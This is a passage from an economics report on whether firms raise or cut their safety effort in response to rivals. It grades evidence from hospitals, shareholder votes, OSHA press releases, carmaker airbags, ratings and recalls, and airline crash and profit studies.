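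They repeated this for 16 measures of quality, most of them closely related to safety, such as death rates and readmissions. Seven showed a positive slope: overall mortality, deaths from stroke, readmissions after strokes and knee replacements, and three measures from patient surveys. The slopes were between about 0.17 and 0.29, meaning that a hospital's quality was 1.7% to 2.9% higher if its rivals' quality was 10% higher. Four were significant at the usual 5% level and three only at 10%. With 16 measures, one or two would pass the 10% test by chance. The other nine, including deaths after surgery, showed no clear response in either direction.

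When prices are fixed, a hospital that loses patients to a better rival can have more reason to improve its own quality, which makes the slope positive. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, by contrast, a firm that loses customers to a safer rival has less reason to invest. The difference can arise when a hospital is crowded and each additional patient costs more to treat than the last. Losing some patients then makes the next one cheaper to treat and so more profitable, and the hospital gains more from improving its quality to win patients back. In Gravelle and colleagues' model, the slope turns negative if costs per patient instead fall as a hospital gets busier, provided that a rival's quality doesn't change how strongly patients respond to the hospital's own.

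Gravelle and colleagues also tested for common causes. If an unhealthy local population or another shared condition explained the results, a hospital's record in one speciality should also track its neighbours' record in a different one. The only such link they found was between a hospital's readmissions after hip replacements and its rivals' readmissions after knee replacements, and the same department usually handles both. This is good evidence against a cause that affects every speciality in an area, but weaker evidence against one that affects a single speciality. They also accept that hospitals may pick up new techniques from their neighbours, which would be a response to rivals, but through learning rather than competition for patients.

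The later study by Longo and colleagues covered eight measures of hospital quality over four years, from 2010/11 to 2013/14. Because they observed each hospital repeatedly, they could control for anything about it that stayed the same throughout. They also added more data on the age, education, employment and health of people living nearby. Before these adjustments, neighbouring hospitals were clearly similar on four of the eight measures. The adjustments removed most of this similarity, and differences in the local population accounted for much of it.

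Overall mortality was the main exception, with a slope of 0.17 in the model covering all four years. Patients' overall satisfaction had a slope of 0.11, but this was no longer significant once Longo and colleagues controlled for the characteristics of rival hospitals. As another check, they predicted rivals' current quality from its level two or three years earlier, reasoning that a hospital wouldn't wait that long to react. They again found little sign of a response, except for mortality in one year and emergency readmissions in another. This check can't fully rule out a shared cause, because a shared local condition can easily last three years.

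Longo and colleagues conclude that hospitals generally don't respond to their neighbours' quality, and the two studies together seem to support that. The case for a positive slope now rests largely on overall mortality. But patients in an area may become sicker over time in ways the mortality figures don't fully adjust for, which would raise deaths at every nearby hospital. Both studies also measure the results of safety effort, such as deaths, rather than the money or staff time hospitals put into it.

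### Narrow shareholder votes

*Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, by Cao, Liang and Zhan, uses an event that comes closer to affecting only one firm. Shareholders of US companies sometimes vote on proposals about social responsibility, such as a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Whether a proposal gets 49.9% or 50.1% of the votes is close to chance and should have nothing to do with the company's competitors. So if competitors behave differently after a narrow pass than after a narrow failure, the vote is a plausible reason.

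The study covers votes from 1997 to 2011 and 3,452 competitors, which Cao and colleagues identified by comparing product descriptions in companies' annual reports. They scored each competitor's social responsibility from −4 to 4. In the year after a vote, competitors of firms where the proposal narrowly passed scored 0.16 points higher than competitors of firms where it narrowly failed, a difference of more than a third of the standard deviation. The effect was stronger among firms with more similar products, and it did not appear among firms that weren't competitors or after votes on other subjects.

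This looks like strategic complementarity, but several things limit what it implies about safety. Cao and colleagues deliberately left product safety and quality out of the score because the law is more likely to dictate what firms do there. The score covers community relations, diversity, employees and the environment. Competitors also raised their scores mostly by adding voluntary initiatives, and less by reducing the harms that count against them. A firm could copy a rival's visible programmes without making anyone safer. The votes also aren't binding, so a narrow pass signals that a firm may change its effort but doesn't measure any change. Turning the 0.16 into a slope would require dividing it by the change the vote caused at the voting firm.

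The vote outcomes may also not be random. The main estimate uses votes up to about 16 percentage points from the threshold, which is a wide range for votes described as narrow. Only 135 votes fall in that range, although the result also holds with half the range. Bach and Metzger (2019), in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?*, found that management wins close votes on shareholder proposals much more often than activists do, and they warn against using this design routinely. Cao and colleagues tested for this pattern in their own sample and didn't find it. If management does influence close results, firms on either side of the threshold differ in how hard their managers fought the proposal. Their competitors might then differ too, for example if whole industries resist such proposals.

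It is also unclear what the competitors were responding to. Their share prices fell in the days around the vote when a proposal passed. In an earlier draft of *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that competitors were copying each other without much information. The version published in *Management Science* in 2019 presents the copying as a strategic response to a competitive threat, because prices fell more for firms that would find it harder to catch up. In a news article from his university (Sim, 2018), Liang calls a passed proposal "bad news for rival firms". A third possibility is that managers saw the vote as a warning about what their own shareholders might demand next. *Institutional Investor Horizon and CSR Peer Imitation* lends this some support, as it finds imitation among competitors with many long-term investors.

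Whatever the motive, the competitors' share prices fell while their scores rose. No one could have predicted from the share prices alone whether these firms would increase their efforts, reduce them or leave them unchanged.

### Workplaces near one that a regulator has named

The strongest of the four designs concerns workplace safety, which is closer to this report's subject than social responsibility is. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a general rule of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to penalties above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this threshold to study what happened at other workplaces.

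A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the first. OSHA didn't announce the threshold for press releases, so firms had little chance to aim for a penalty just below it. Johnson compared later inspections at the neighbours of workplaces on either side of the threshold, counting as neighbours those in the same sector and within 5 kilometres. Any shared cause, such as a local recession or a new safety rule, should affect both groups of neighbours equally. In Johnson's 2017 draft, a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at each neighbouring workplace, a drop of 73%. For comparison, a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 48%, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published paper. Injuries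 fell too, and Johnson's slides from 2022 show better compliance up to 50 kilometres away.

So firms can change their safety effort a great deal because of news about another firm, without responding to that firm's safety. Workplaces just above and just below the threshold had been caught with violations that carried similar penalties, but they differed in publicity. Johnson concludes that employers improved to avoid a costly reaction from their own workers. The improvement appeared only where unions were strong, which fits this explanation, because workers there can do more with bad publicity. A press release may also have convinced managers that OSHA had become stricter, in which case the neighbours were responding to the regulator.

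These results don't identify the slope of a firm's response to its rivals' safety effort. After a press release reported that one workplace was unsafe, its neighbours became safer, which looks like strategic substitution. But if the named workplace also improved after the bad publicity, both became safer together, which looks like complementarity. The data fit either description because the press release put pressure on every employer that read about it, which a change in a rival's safety effort would not do. Two workplaces in the same sector and town also don't necessarily compete for customers.

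### Grading the evidence

Grading each study by what it measures makes evidence from different industries easier to compare. Only Grade 1 studies measure the slope, which is how much a firm changes its safety effort in response to a change in its rivals' effort.

| Grade | What the researcher observes | What it can show about the slope | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct response | A firm's safety effort, or its safety record, when a rival's changes | Its sign and perhaps its size, if common causes are ruled out | Hospitals and their neighbours' quality |
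| 2. Response to accidents or disclosures | A firm's safety effort after a rival's accident, recall or published violation | That firms react to news about rivals, but not how they would react to a rival's greater care | Workplaces near one named by OSHA |
| 3. Share-price spillovers | A firm's market value after a rival's accident or announcement | The spillover, which can have either sign whatever the slope | Competitors' share prices around shareholder votes |
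| 4. Effect of competition | Safety in markets with more or fewer firms | Nothing without further assumptions | US railroad mergers |

The evidence that competitors' social responsibility scores respond to shareholder votes is close to grade 1, except that it doesn't concern safety. The grades don't measure how well a study rules out common causes. Johnson's study is only grade 2, but its conclusion is more secure than that of the first hospital study, where better controls later removed most of the apparent response. A grade 1 study that finds two firms' safety spending rising together under the same regulator may be very weak evidence that either firm is following the other.

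## Do carmakers follow one another on safety?

Carmakers spend on safety when they design a car and again when they recall a defective one. In design, they have sometimes followed each other closely, but usually while a regulator or crash-test body was pushing them all the same way. Recalls by different firms also tend to come close together, which could mean carmakers copy each other's caution or that they wait for a rival to go first.

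### Airbags

General Motors (GM) sold cars with airbags in model years 1974 to 1976, had little success and stopped. Mercedes-Benz was the next to offer them in the United States, in 1984. *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004) reports that other carmakers held back because they didn't know how customers would react. In those years, other carmakers didn't visibly respond when one firm offered airbags.

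In July 1984 the US government announced that new cars would need restraints that work without the occupant buckling up. The rule covered 10% of cars in the 1987 model year and all cars by 1990. Carmakers could satisfy it with automatic seat belts, which cost less than airbags, but the three big Detroit companies' sales of cars with airbags still rose from just over 400,000 in 1989 to almost two million in 1990. Chrysler pushed airbags hardest, Ford somewhat less, and GM followed them. Japanese makers had mostly chosen automatic belts, and only 6% of the cars they sold in the US in the 1990 model year had airbags. By the 1992 model year 54% did, slightly above the American makers' 49.5%.

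This is probably the clearest case of carmakers matching their rivals' safety equipment. The 1984 rule can't fully explain it, because Japanese makers could have kept using automatic belts. Congress made airbags compulsory only in December 1991, when 1992 models were already on sale, and gave carmakers several years to comply, though they may have expected the law. Fewer than a tenth of buyers ranked safety as a car's most important attribute in the 1980s, compared with about a third in the 1990s, and many disliked automatic belts. These preferences would have pushed every carmaker towards airbags even if none had watched the others.

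Rivals' airbags may have caused some of buyers' growing interest in safety. Abeles argues that seeing airbags in showrooms and the media made shoppers care more about safety. If so, Chrysler's airbags made it more profitable for Toyota to fit its own, and the two firms' airbag decisions would be strategic complements. Falling costs could have had the same effect. Airbags became much cheaper as production grew, so where carmakers shared a supplier, one firm's orders would have lowered the price for the others.

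This evidence is grade 1 on the previous section's scale because it concerns what firms fitted after their rivals did, but it does little to rule out common causes. It suggests that carmakers added safety equipment in response to their rivals around 1990 but barely responded in the decade before, when the first firm to sell airbags gained little from doing so.

### Crash ratings and safety awards

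The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit founded by insurers, runs its own crash tests and publishes the ratings. The related Highway Loss Data Institute compared how quickly carmakers improved on different tests. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) reports that the share of tested vehicles with a good rating rose by an average of 2 percentage points a year on a frontal test introduced in 1995, and by 6 points a year on a harder frontal test introduced in 2012.

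The researchers say carmakers hurried to improve their ratings because ratings had become a more important marketing tool. That is plausible, but the comparison may exaggerate the change. The average for the older test covers more than two decades, and the share of new models with a good rating can't rise much further once most of them earn one.

The same research compared how quickly individual safety features spread. Rear cameras, which the government had made compulsory, and automatic braking, which carmakers had promised to fit, spread faster after the rule and the pledge were announced. Headlights that turn with the road had no comparable rule or pledge, and their share of registered vehicles was growing by only about one percentage point a year. None of this shows whether carmakers responded to each other, because ratings, rules and pledges gave them shared reasons to add safety features.

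Safety ratings affect sales, which gives carmakers a reason to watch their rivals' results. IIHS gives its Top Safety Pick award to models that meet thresholds it changes from year to year. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) uses those changes to separate the effect of the award from the effect of the car's test results. In Texas from 2014 to 2019, winning the award raised a model's sales by about 11%, enough to lift a typical model's market share from 0.6% to about 0.66%. Part of this gain probably came from advertising, because carmakers and dealers promote the awards.

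The study's demand model implies that an award is worth slightly less when rivals have one too, though the study did not test this. In the model, a car's market share is its attractiveness divided by the total attractiveness of all cars on sale. For a car with a 0.6% share, winning the award adds 0.066 percentage points if no rival has it and 0.059 points if every rival has it and total sales stay the same. That is about a tenth less, so rivals' awards are weak substitutes. An award for a single rival model would make almost no difference. These figures hold prices fixed and follow from the model's formula, so they are not evidence of how carmakers respond.

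Buyers can also respond to one another in ways that make the roads more dangerous. A heavier car protects its own occupants better but is more dangerous to people in other cars. IIHS ratings currently leave weight out. Duong and Scott calculate that if the ratings included it, weight would be a strategic complement among buyers, who would respond to a 100-pound rise in the average car's weight by choosing cars about 7 pounds heavier.

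### The automatic-braking pledge

Twenty carmakers voluntarily pledged in 2016 to fit automatic emergency braking to at least 95% of the lighter vehicles they made for the US market by the production year ending in August 2023. IIHS and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, brokered the agreement. All 20 met the target, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

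| Production year ending in August | Carmakers that had met the target |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 |
| 2020 | 10 |
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 | 20 |

The leaders' progress doesn't seem to have sped up the last few carmakers. When ten carmakers had met the pledge, five others still fitted automatic emergency braking to fewer than half of their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Stellantis, the maker of Jeep and Chrysler, went from 43% in 2021 to over 95% a year later, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). GM, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche rose from between 70% and 75% to at least 96% in the final year.

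These firms appear to have been trying to meet a deadline more than to match their rivals. But carmakers often add equipment when they redesign a model, so a firm that wanted to match its rivals might have taken years to do it.

The pledge's success doesn't show whether carmakers raise or cut safety effort when their rivals raise theirs, since firms can gain from a joint increase in either case. Carmakers might also have fitted the system without the pledge, to get the extra sales that came with a safety award. The pledge required only modest braking, such as slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in one of two low-speed tests. That performance earned an "advanced" rating from IIHS, and a car needed at least that rating to win the 2018 Top Safety Pick.

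Heavier vehicles are a useful comparison because the carmakers had until 2025 or later to include them in the pledge. By 2023 Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had fitted automatic braking to all of their vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, Ford to 78%, and GM to 6%. At least at that point, GM wasn't matching its rivals before the deadline. The carmakers reported these figures themselves, and IIHS had an interest in the pledge's success because it had helped arrange it.

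### Protection that the test doesn't measure

Carmakers may follow each other only on the kinds of safety that someone measures. A federal rule introduced in 1994 required cars to pass a side-impact test with a single crash dummy, modelled on a man of about 5 feet 8 inches and 170 pounds. In *Measurement for Dummies?* (2025), Jane Wu examined whether carmakers also protected people of other sizes.

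Wu analyzed more than 29,000 crashes between 1991 and 2007. After the rule took effect, the risk of death fell by about 72% for people of roughly the dummy's size but only about 41% for everyone else, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard*. Some firms had a record of recalling unsafe cars before the government ordered them to, and held patents that drew heavily on research into measurement and testing. These firms reduced deaths by about 54% across all body sizes. Firms with neither trait reduced deaths by about 63% among people of the dummy's size, with no statistically significant improvement for anyone else.

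Wu did not study how firms responded to their rivals, so this is only indirect evidence on the slope. Still, some of these firms provided protection that others didn't, though all faced the same rule and sold to the same public. If carmakers readily copied each other's hidden safety improvements, the difference would probably have been smaller. Theory also predicts little copying, since a buyer could hardly tell how well a car would protect a small woman in a side impact. A study that relied on test scores could therefore overstate how far carmakers follow each other on safety as a whole.

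### Recalls in clusters

*Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) studied 3,117 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013. It used a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, each carmaker has a background chance of announcing a recall on any given day. A recall by another carmaker raises that chance, and the effect fades over time. The model estimates whether each recall more likely reflected the background chance or followed a rival's recall.

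By this method, 73% of recalls fell into clusters. A typical cluster formed after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with an average of 7.6 recalls following the first. The first firm to issue a recall had a share-price fall up to 67% larger than the firms that followed. Followers' share prices fell least when they issued their recalls soon after the first, and the first firm's fell more the longer it had been since the last cluster.

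Clusters of this size are less surprising than they sound, because about six of the 3,117 recalls would fall in any 34-day period if they were spread evenly over the 48 years. A better test is whether one recall makes another more likely. In a separate check by Mukherjee and colleagues, a recall raised the chance of another by about 2% to 8% on each of the following 15 days, which adds up to roughly one extra recall for every ten. Yet the Hawkes model classifies nearly two thirds of all recalls as followers. These two results are hard to reconcile. If the smaller one is closer to the truth, carmakers' recalls affect one another much less than the 73% suggests.

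The stock-market penalty for recalling first also seems brief. Between the day before a recall and five days after it, the first firm's shares lost 0.89% on average and the followers' lost 0.22%. When the period was extended to 25 days after the recall, neither group's average loss was statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Who gains or loses when a rival recalls

A recall could help rivals if buyers switch to them, or hurt them if doubts spread to their cars too, and studies of carmakers' share prices disagree about which effect is stronger. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that competitors' shareholders also lost money. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in a re-examination under the same title, removed recalls that overlapped with others and found no significant effect on competitors. Removing these left 29 of the original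 63 car recalls, according to Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis. The overlap matters because if Ford recalls a car on Monday and Honda does so on Thursday, a fall in Honda's share price that week may have nothing to do with Ford.

A recall's effect on rivals may depend on how similar buyers think the firms are. *Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms* (Kromer, 2015) describes a study by Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis, who tracked more than 1,000 car websites over 18 months and compared Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler. A Toyota recall also increased negative talk about Honda and Nissan, but reduced it for Chrysler, whose sales and market value rose for a time. On average, the online talk that followed a rival's recall removed $7.3 million from the market value of a carmaker with no recall of its own, which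 is a tiny loss for a company of this size.

Studies of other industries also disagree about whether recalls hurt rivals. *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013) examined 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer products from 2006 to 2010. Over the 11 trading days around the announcement, the recalling firms lost 1.72% of their value and their main suppliers lost 1.23%. Rivals also lost a little, and they lost more when the recalling firm lost more. But *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 US recalls from 1990 to 2014, reports short-term gains for rivals. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) suggests that recalls do hurt rivals, since toymakers that had recalled nothing also lost sales during a wave of toy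 recalls in 2007.

All of this is grade 3 evidence or similar, so we can't infer the slope from it. Even the recalling firms did not clearly spend more on preventing the next defect. Kini and colleagues found that these firms increased their advertising, but found no consistent change in their research or capital spending.

Contagion can make the penalty for followers look smaller than it is. If investors mark down every carmaker when the first one announces a recall, a follower takes part of its loss before its own announcement. Measuring only the fall after that announcement would then exaggerate how much the follower saved by waiting.

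### Following a rival or waiting for one

A carmaker may know about a defect for months but delay its recall until a rival issues one and attracts the bad publicity. The delayed recall then looks like an attempt to match the rival's caution. Mukherjee and colleagues favour this explanation for recalls that come soon after a rival's, and a simplified version of their model shows how it works.

Suppose a carmaker has found a defect. A recall costs it L if it goes first and a smaller amount, F, if a rival has just gone first. Leaving the cars on the road for another month costs the firm C, for example in lawsuits, and there is a probability r that a rival will announce a recall in that month. If the firm waits one month and then recalls its cars, its expected cost is C + rF + (1 − r)L. Waiting is cheaper than going first when

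C < r(L − F).

If L is $50 million, F is $30 million and r is 50%, the firm waits another month if doing so costs it less than $10 million. If r rises to 80%, that threshold rises to $16 million. A rival that is quicker to recall its cars therefore gives the firm more reason to delay. Once the rival has announced a recall, the firm should follow quickly, because the discount for following shrinks with time. Prompt recalls are therefore strategic substitutes before the first announcement and complements after it, so a study that covered only the weeks after a recall would miss the incentive to delay.

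Toyota and GM both hesitated before recalling cars they knew were defective, according to a study quoted in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021). Toyota's recall over unintended acceleration was associated with 37 deaths, and GM's recall over faulty ignition switches with 124. These cases show that carmakers sometimes delay recalls, but not that Toyota or GM was waiting for a rival.

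Most clusters don't seem to come from several carmakers buying the same faulty part, or from one firm's recall prompting others to check their own cars for the same problem. In about 70% of clusters, none of the later recalls involved the same component as the first. In August 2017, for example, Ford recalled cars with leaky fuel tank valves. Honda followed within days with a fuel tank recall, which might have been related, but Chrysler's recall was for an oil hose.

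News coverage is a more plausible common cause. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, by Astvansh, Wang and Shi, covers 22 carmakers from 2009 to 2020. More news about the safety of a carmaker's products led it to make more voluntary recalls, but only for severe defects. If one big recall leads reporters to look harder at the whole industry, several firms could issue recalls within weeks of each other even if none of them is watching its rivals.

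Recalls of the same models in different countries show how much discretion carmakers have. *Do multinationals discriminate?* (Geng and Shi, 2024) compared recalls in the US and China from 2004 to 2020. Carmakers recalled in China only 12% to 13% of the defective models they had recalled in the US. In Taiwan, where firms must match any foreign recall that applies to their cars, the rate was over 74%. Some cars sold in China may have lacked the faulty part, but the gap narrowed after 2012, when China began requiring carmakers to report their foreign recalls, and it was smaller when official Chinese news outlets covered the US recall. In many of these cases, the carmaker already knew about the defect and changed its behaviour in response to pressure from regulators or publicity.

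The clusters suggest that a carmaker is somewhat more likely to issue a recall in the two weeks after a rival does. A rival's recall is both safety effort and news that its cars were defective, so this evidence falls between grade 1 and grade 2. It doesn't show that a more careful rival makes a carmaker more careful overall, and if firms are waiting for each other, the effect could be to make it less careful.

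According to Roddel, NHTSA does not require carmakers to report when they first learned of a defect, whereas the Food and Drug Administration collects such dates for drugs and medical devices. With these dates, researchers could check whether carmakers that followed a rival's recall had found their own defects before or after it.

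## Do airlines follow one another on safety?

Airlines hardly ever say that they are safer than a competitor, whereas carmakers advertise their crash ratings. The leading airlines of rich countries also have such similar accident records that statisticians can't reliably rank them. Airlines may be matching each other's safety effort, but the similarity could also arise because they follow similar rules, fly similar aircraft, and may get little reason from passengers to stand out on safety.

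### Why safety records look alike

*Airline Safety* (Barnett, Abraham and Schimmel, 1979) compared the fatal accidents of 58 major airlines. The records of the 18 main US domestic airlines differed by less than chance alone would produce. The 40 international airlines did differ, and large airlines from "Westernized" countries had better records than airlines based in most Latin American, Middle Eastern and Eastern European countries. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) reported little variation among the major airlines of the developed world over the previous decade.

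Similar accident records are weak evidence that airlines put similar effort into safety, because fatal accidents are rare. The 35 US airlines that Rose (1990) studied in *Profitability and Product Quality* averaged about one fatal accident per airline every six years between 1957 and 1986. Suppose one airline has that average risk and another has twice as much. If accidents happen at random, there is about a 30% chance that the riskier airline will have no more fatal accidents than the safer one over ten years.

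Even equal effort wouldn't show that airlines match each other. In the first section's example, two identical firms chose the same level of safety whether the slope was positive, zero or negative.

Savage thinks airlines are alike in safety mainly because passengers can't see the differences. Advertising a low crash rate might reveal them, but it might also remind passengers that planes crash and discourage them from flying with any airline. Airlines therefore hint at safety instead, for example by praising the experience of their mechanics. If Savage is right, the slope is close to zero, meaning that an airline barely changes its safety effort when its rivals change theirs.

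Regulation also makes airlines more alike. In 1978 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, tightened its rules on pilots, training and maintenance for commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. *Fear of Flying?*, a research review by Rose (1991), reports that these airlines' passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. New rules can also follow a crash. Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues reviewed accidents from 1988 to 2003 and found that a few milestone accidents led to significant changes in policy, regulation and technology. If every airline becomes safer after a rival's crash, new rules from the regulator may be the reason.

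Airlines also buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers. Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, quotes an Airbus estimate that one generation of jets had 85% fewer fatal crashes into terrain than the generation before. An airline that replaced its old jets got much of that improvement whatever its rivals did.

International routes offer a test of whether airlines match the safety of the rivals they meet. Savage cites a study by Barnett covering 2000 to 2007, in which the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from rich countries and about 1 in 800,000, or 17 times as high, on airlines from the least developed group. Differences within each group were too small to distinguish from chance. Airlines from different groups compete on some routes, and if they readily matched each other, the gap would probably be smaller. The test is rough because an airline chooses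 its safety level for its whole network and may meet these rivals on only a few routes. Still, an airline's safety seems to depend more on its home country than on its competitors, which suggests that shared causes matter more than imitation.

### What a crash does to the airline and its rivals

Most passengers seem to keep flying with an airline even after a crash, the most visible news they get about its safety. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found little or no loss of demand after US crashes before 1978, when the government began deregulating fares and routes, and only weak signs of a loss after later crashes. According to Rose's review, airlines lost an average of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic in total after each of the 13 crashes they studied from 1978 to 1985, mostly in the first two months. In their larger sample,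 going back to 1962, a crash with passengers on board lowered the airline's share price by about 1.5% over two days, an average loss of $12 million in 1990 prices.

Traffic figures can understate the damage, because an airline may cut its fares to keep passengers. Corbet (2020) found that Malaysia Airlines did this after its two disasters in 2014, but its traffic still fell rapidly.

The effect on rivals is even harder to detect. Borenstein and Zimmerman found no clear change in demand for other airlines. After the eight largest crashes, each with at least 100 deaths, other airlines may have gained about 1% in traffic for a month, but their share prices didn't move. Crashes in Taiwan had larger effects. Savage reports a study by Wong and Yeh of crashes there from 1981 to 1999. The airline that crashed lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months on average, and other airlines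 temporarily lost about 5%. Some passengers may have switched to other airlines, but more must have stopped flying.

Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to separate the two effects. They measured how far each airline's market overlapped with that of the airline that crashed. An airline that flies the same routes can pick up passengers who switch, while one that flies elsewhere can't. In simplified form, they estimated

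abnormal return = a + b × overlap,

where the abnormal return is the change in an airline's share price beyond what investors would normally expect. A positive b indicates switching, and a negative a indicates contagion. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both.

To see why the separation matters, suppose a is −1% and b is 2%, with overlap running from 0 to 1. A rival's crash then lowers an airline's value by 1% if the two have no overlap and raises it by 1% if they overlap fully. If overlap averages one half, the average change is zero, and anyone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that rivals' crashes don't matter.

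The severity of the crash may determine which effect is stronger. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals' share prices fall after large disasters but rise when few people die. A large disaster may scare people off flying, whereas a smaller accident mostly hurts the airline involved. Borenstein and Zimmerman found a slight traffic gain after the largest US crashes, which points the other way, but their estimate is imprecise.

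A crash can also lower the share prices of other airlines that fly the same aircraft. After an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, the FAA grounded every aircraft of that type. According to Rose, the grounding announcement cut American's share price by 5.3% and that of other airlines with DC-10s by 2.9%, but did not affect airlines without them. Investors may have been reacting to the cost of idle aircraft rather than to a loss of trust.

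All of this is grade 3 evidence about the effects of rivals' accidents, but it makes competition for customers a less likely reason for airlines to respond to each other's safety effort. If even a crash changes so few passengers' choices, a rival's unseen improvement in maintenance should change almost none, so this competition probably makes the slope close to zero. Contagion gives airlines a stake in each other's safety, but we can't tell from average losses whether they respond by free-riding or by taking more care.

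### Profits, deregulation and competition

An airline's safety may depend more clearly on its own finances than on what its rivals do. In Rose's study of 35 airlines, an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. This result was only marginally significant, but the relationship was stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which makes it less likely that good managers simply produce both profits and safety.

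The link seemed strongest for smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear relationship. This may be because the FAA watches large airlines more closely, or because they can borrow more easily in a bad year. Other research is mixed. Oster and colleagues cite work by Madsen suggesting that accidents are most likely at airlines close to their profit targets, where a small saving on safety can decide whether they meet the target.

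One airline's safety could affect another's through profits. A safer rival might win customers and reduce an airline's margin, and the airline might then cut its own safety effort, which would make the slope negative. But Rose estimates that an airline has only about 1% more accidents for each percentage point of margin it loses, so a rival would have to reduce the airline's margin a lot for this effect to matter much. Rose also lacked adequate data on safety spending and had to infer changes in safety from accidents and less serious incidents.

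The years after US deregulation show that accident rates can be a misleading measure of safety effort. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, found that large jet airlines had 36% fewer accidents per departure in 1979–87 than in 1970–78, although many people had feared that fare competition would force airlines to cut corners. Yet pilots had become less experienced on average, and members of the pilots' union reported that airlines were postponing more maintenance. Newer jets needed less maintenance, and some of the earlier spending may have been wasteful. Still, some safety effort had probably fallen, even though the accident rate alone would have suggested that it had risen.

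Deregulation also let in new airlines, some of which had poor records. According to Rose's review, Barnett and Higgins estimated the risk of death at 1 in 870,000 flights on 19 new jet airlines between 1979 and 1986, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. The estimate for the newcomers is very uncertain because only three of them had a fatal accident, one each. Most studies of total accidents found the newcomers no worse than established airlines. The established airlines were much safer than US jet airlines had been in 1971–78, when the risk was 1 in 2.5 million. If they copied less careful newcomers, the effect was too small to stop their records from improving.

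Later studies have asked whether airlines are safer when they face less competition. Sleiman examined 850 US accidents and incidents from 1995 to 2018 and found that more people were hurt per event when the market was more competitive. Sleiman suggests that airlines with less competition earn higher profits and spend some of them on safety, but the study did not measure safety spending or how often accidents happened.

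The size of the effect is hard to believe. A typical change in competition (one standard deviation) was associated with more than five times as many injuries, even though the US market was highly competitive throughout the period. Only 19 of the 850 cases involved a destroyed aircraft, and on average 94% of the people on board those aircraft died. The timing of a few disasters could therefore greatly affect the result.

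Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, counted monthly US accidents and incidents from 1990 to 2014, rather than the injuries they caused. There were fewer when the market was more concentrated, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. Fuel prices had a clearer effect. Accidents and incidents rose by 8% to 9% three months after a 10% rise in jet fuel prices. Airlines also committed more workplace safety violations per inspection after fuel prices rose, which suggests managers were economising on safety.

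Fuel prices are one such common cause, because they put pressure on many airlines at once. Stamolampros also found that a month with more accidents tended to be followed by another. One might expect the opposite if airlines quickly became much more careful after each other's accidents. But lasting pressures on the whole industry could hide such a response, and better training or maintenance may take longer than a month to reduce accidents.

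The studies of deregulation and market concentration are grade 4 evidence, which concerns how intense competition is, not how a firm's safety effort responds to its rivals'. Rose's study doesn't fit any of the four grades, because it relates an airline's safety to its own finances.

### Shared data and partner audits

Airlines do influence each other's safety through formal cooperation. One airline's crash can hurt the others, so each has a reason to want safer rivals, and they lose little by helping because safety wins them so few customers. In the late 1990s US airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies accident and incident data and agrees on safety measures that its members adopt voluntarily.

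Pooling the data helps because each airline sees few warning signs on its own. In the 1980s, the airlines in Rose's study had about 3 accidents and reported 87 incidents, such as near collisions, per million departures. At those rates, an airline with 300,000 flights a year would have about one accident and 26 incidents. If a fault shows up once in a million flights, that airline would see it about once every three years and might dismiss it as a fluke. If ten airlines of that size pooled their reports, they would see it about three times a year.

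Rose warns that safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents than less safe competitors do. A public ranking based on reported incidents could therefore make the most honest airline look unsafe. Airlines are probably more willing to share reports if nobody can use them against the airline that filed them.

Sleiman credits much of the improvement in US airline safety since the 1990s to data sharing and cooperation between regulators, executives and unions. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, US airlines carried about 8 billion passengers over the next twelve years without another fatal crash. But aircraft, engines and ground radar also improved over these decades, and Sleiman doesn't estimate how much data sharing contributed.

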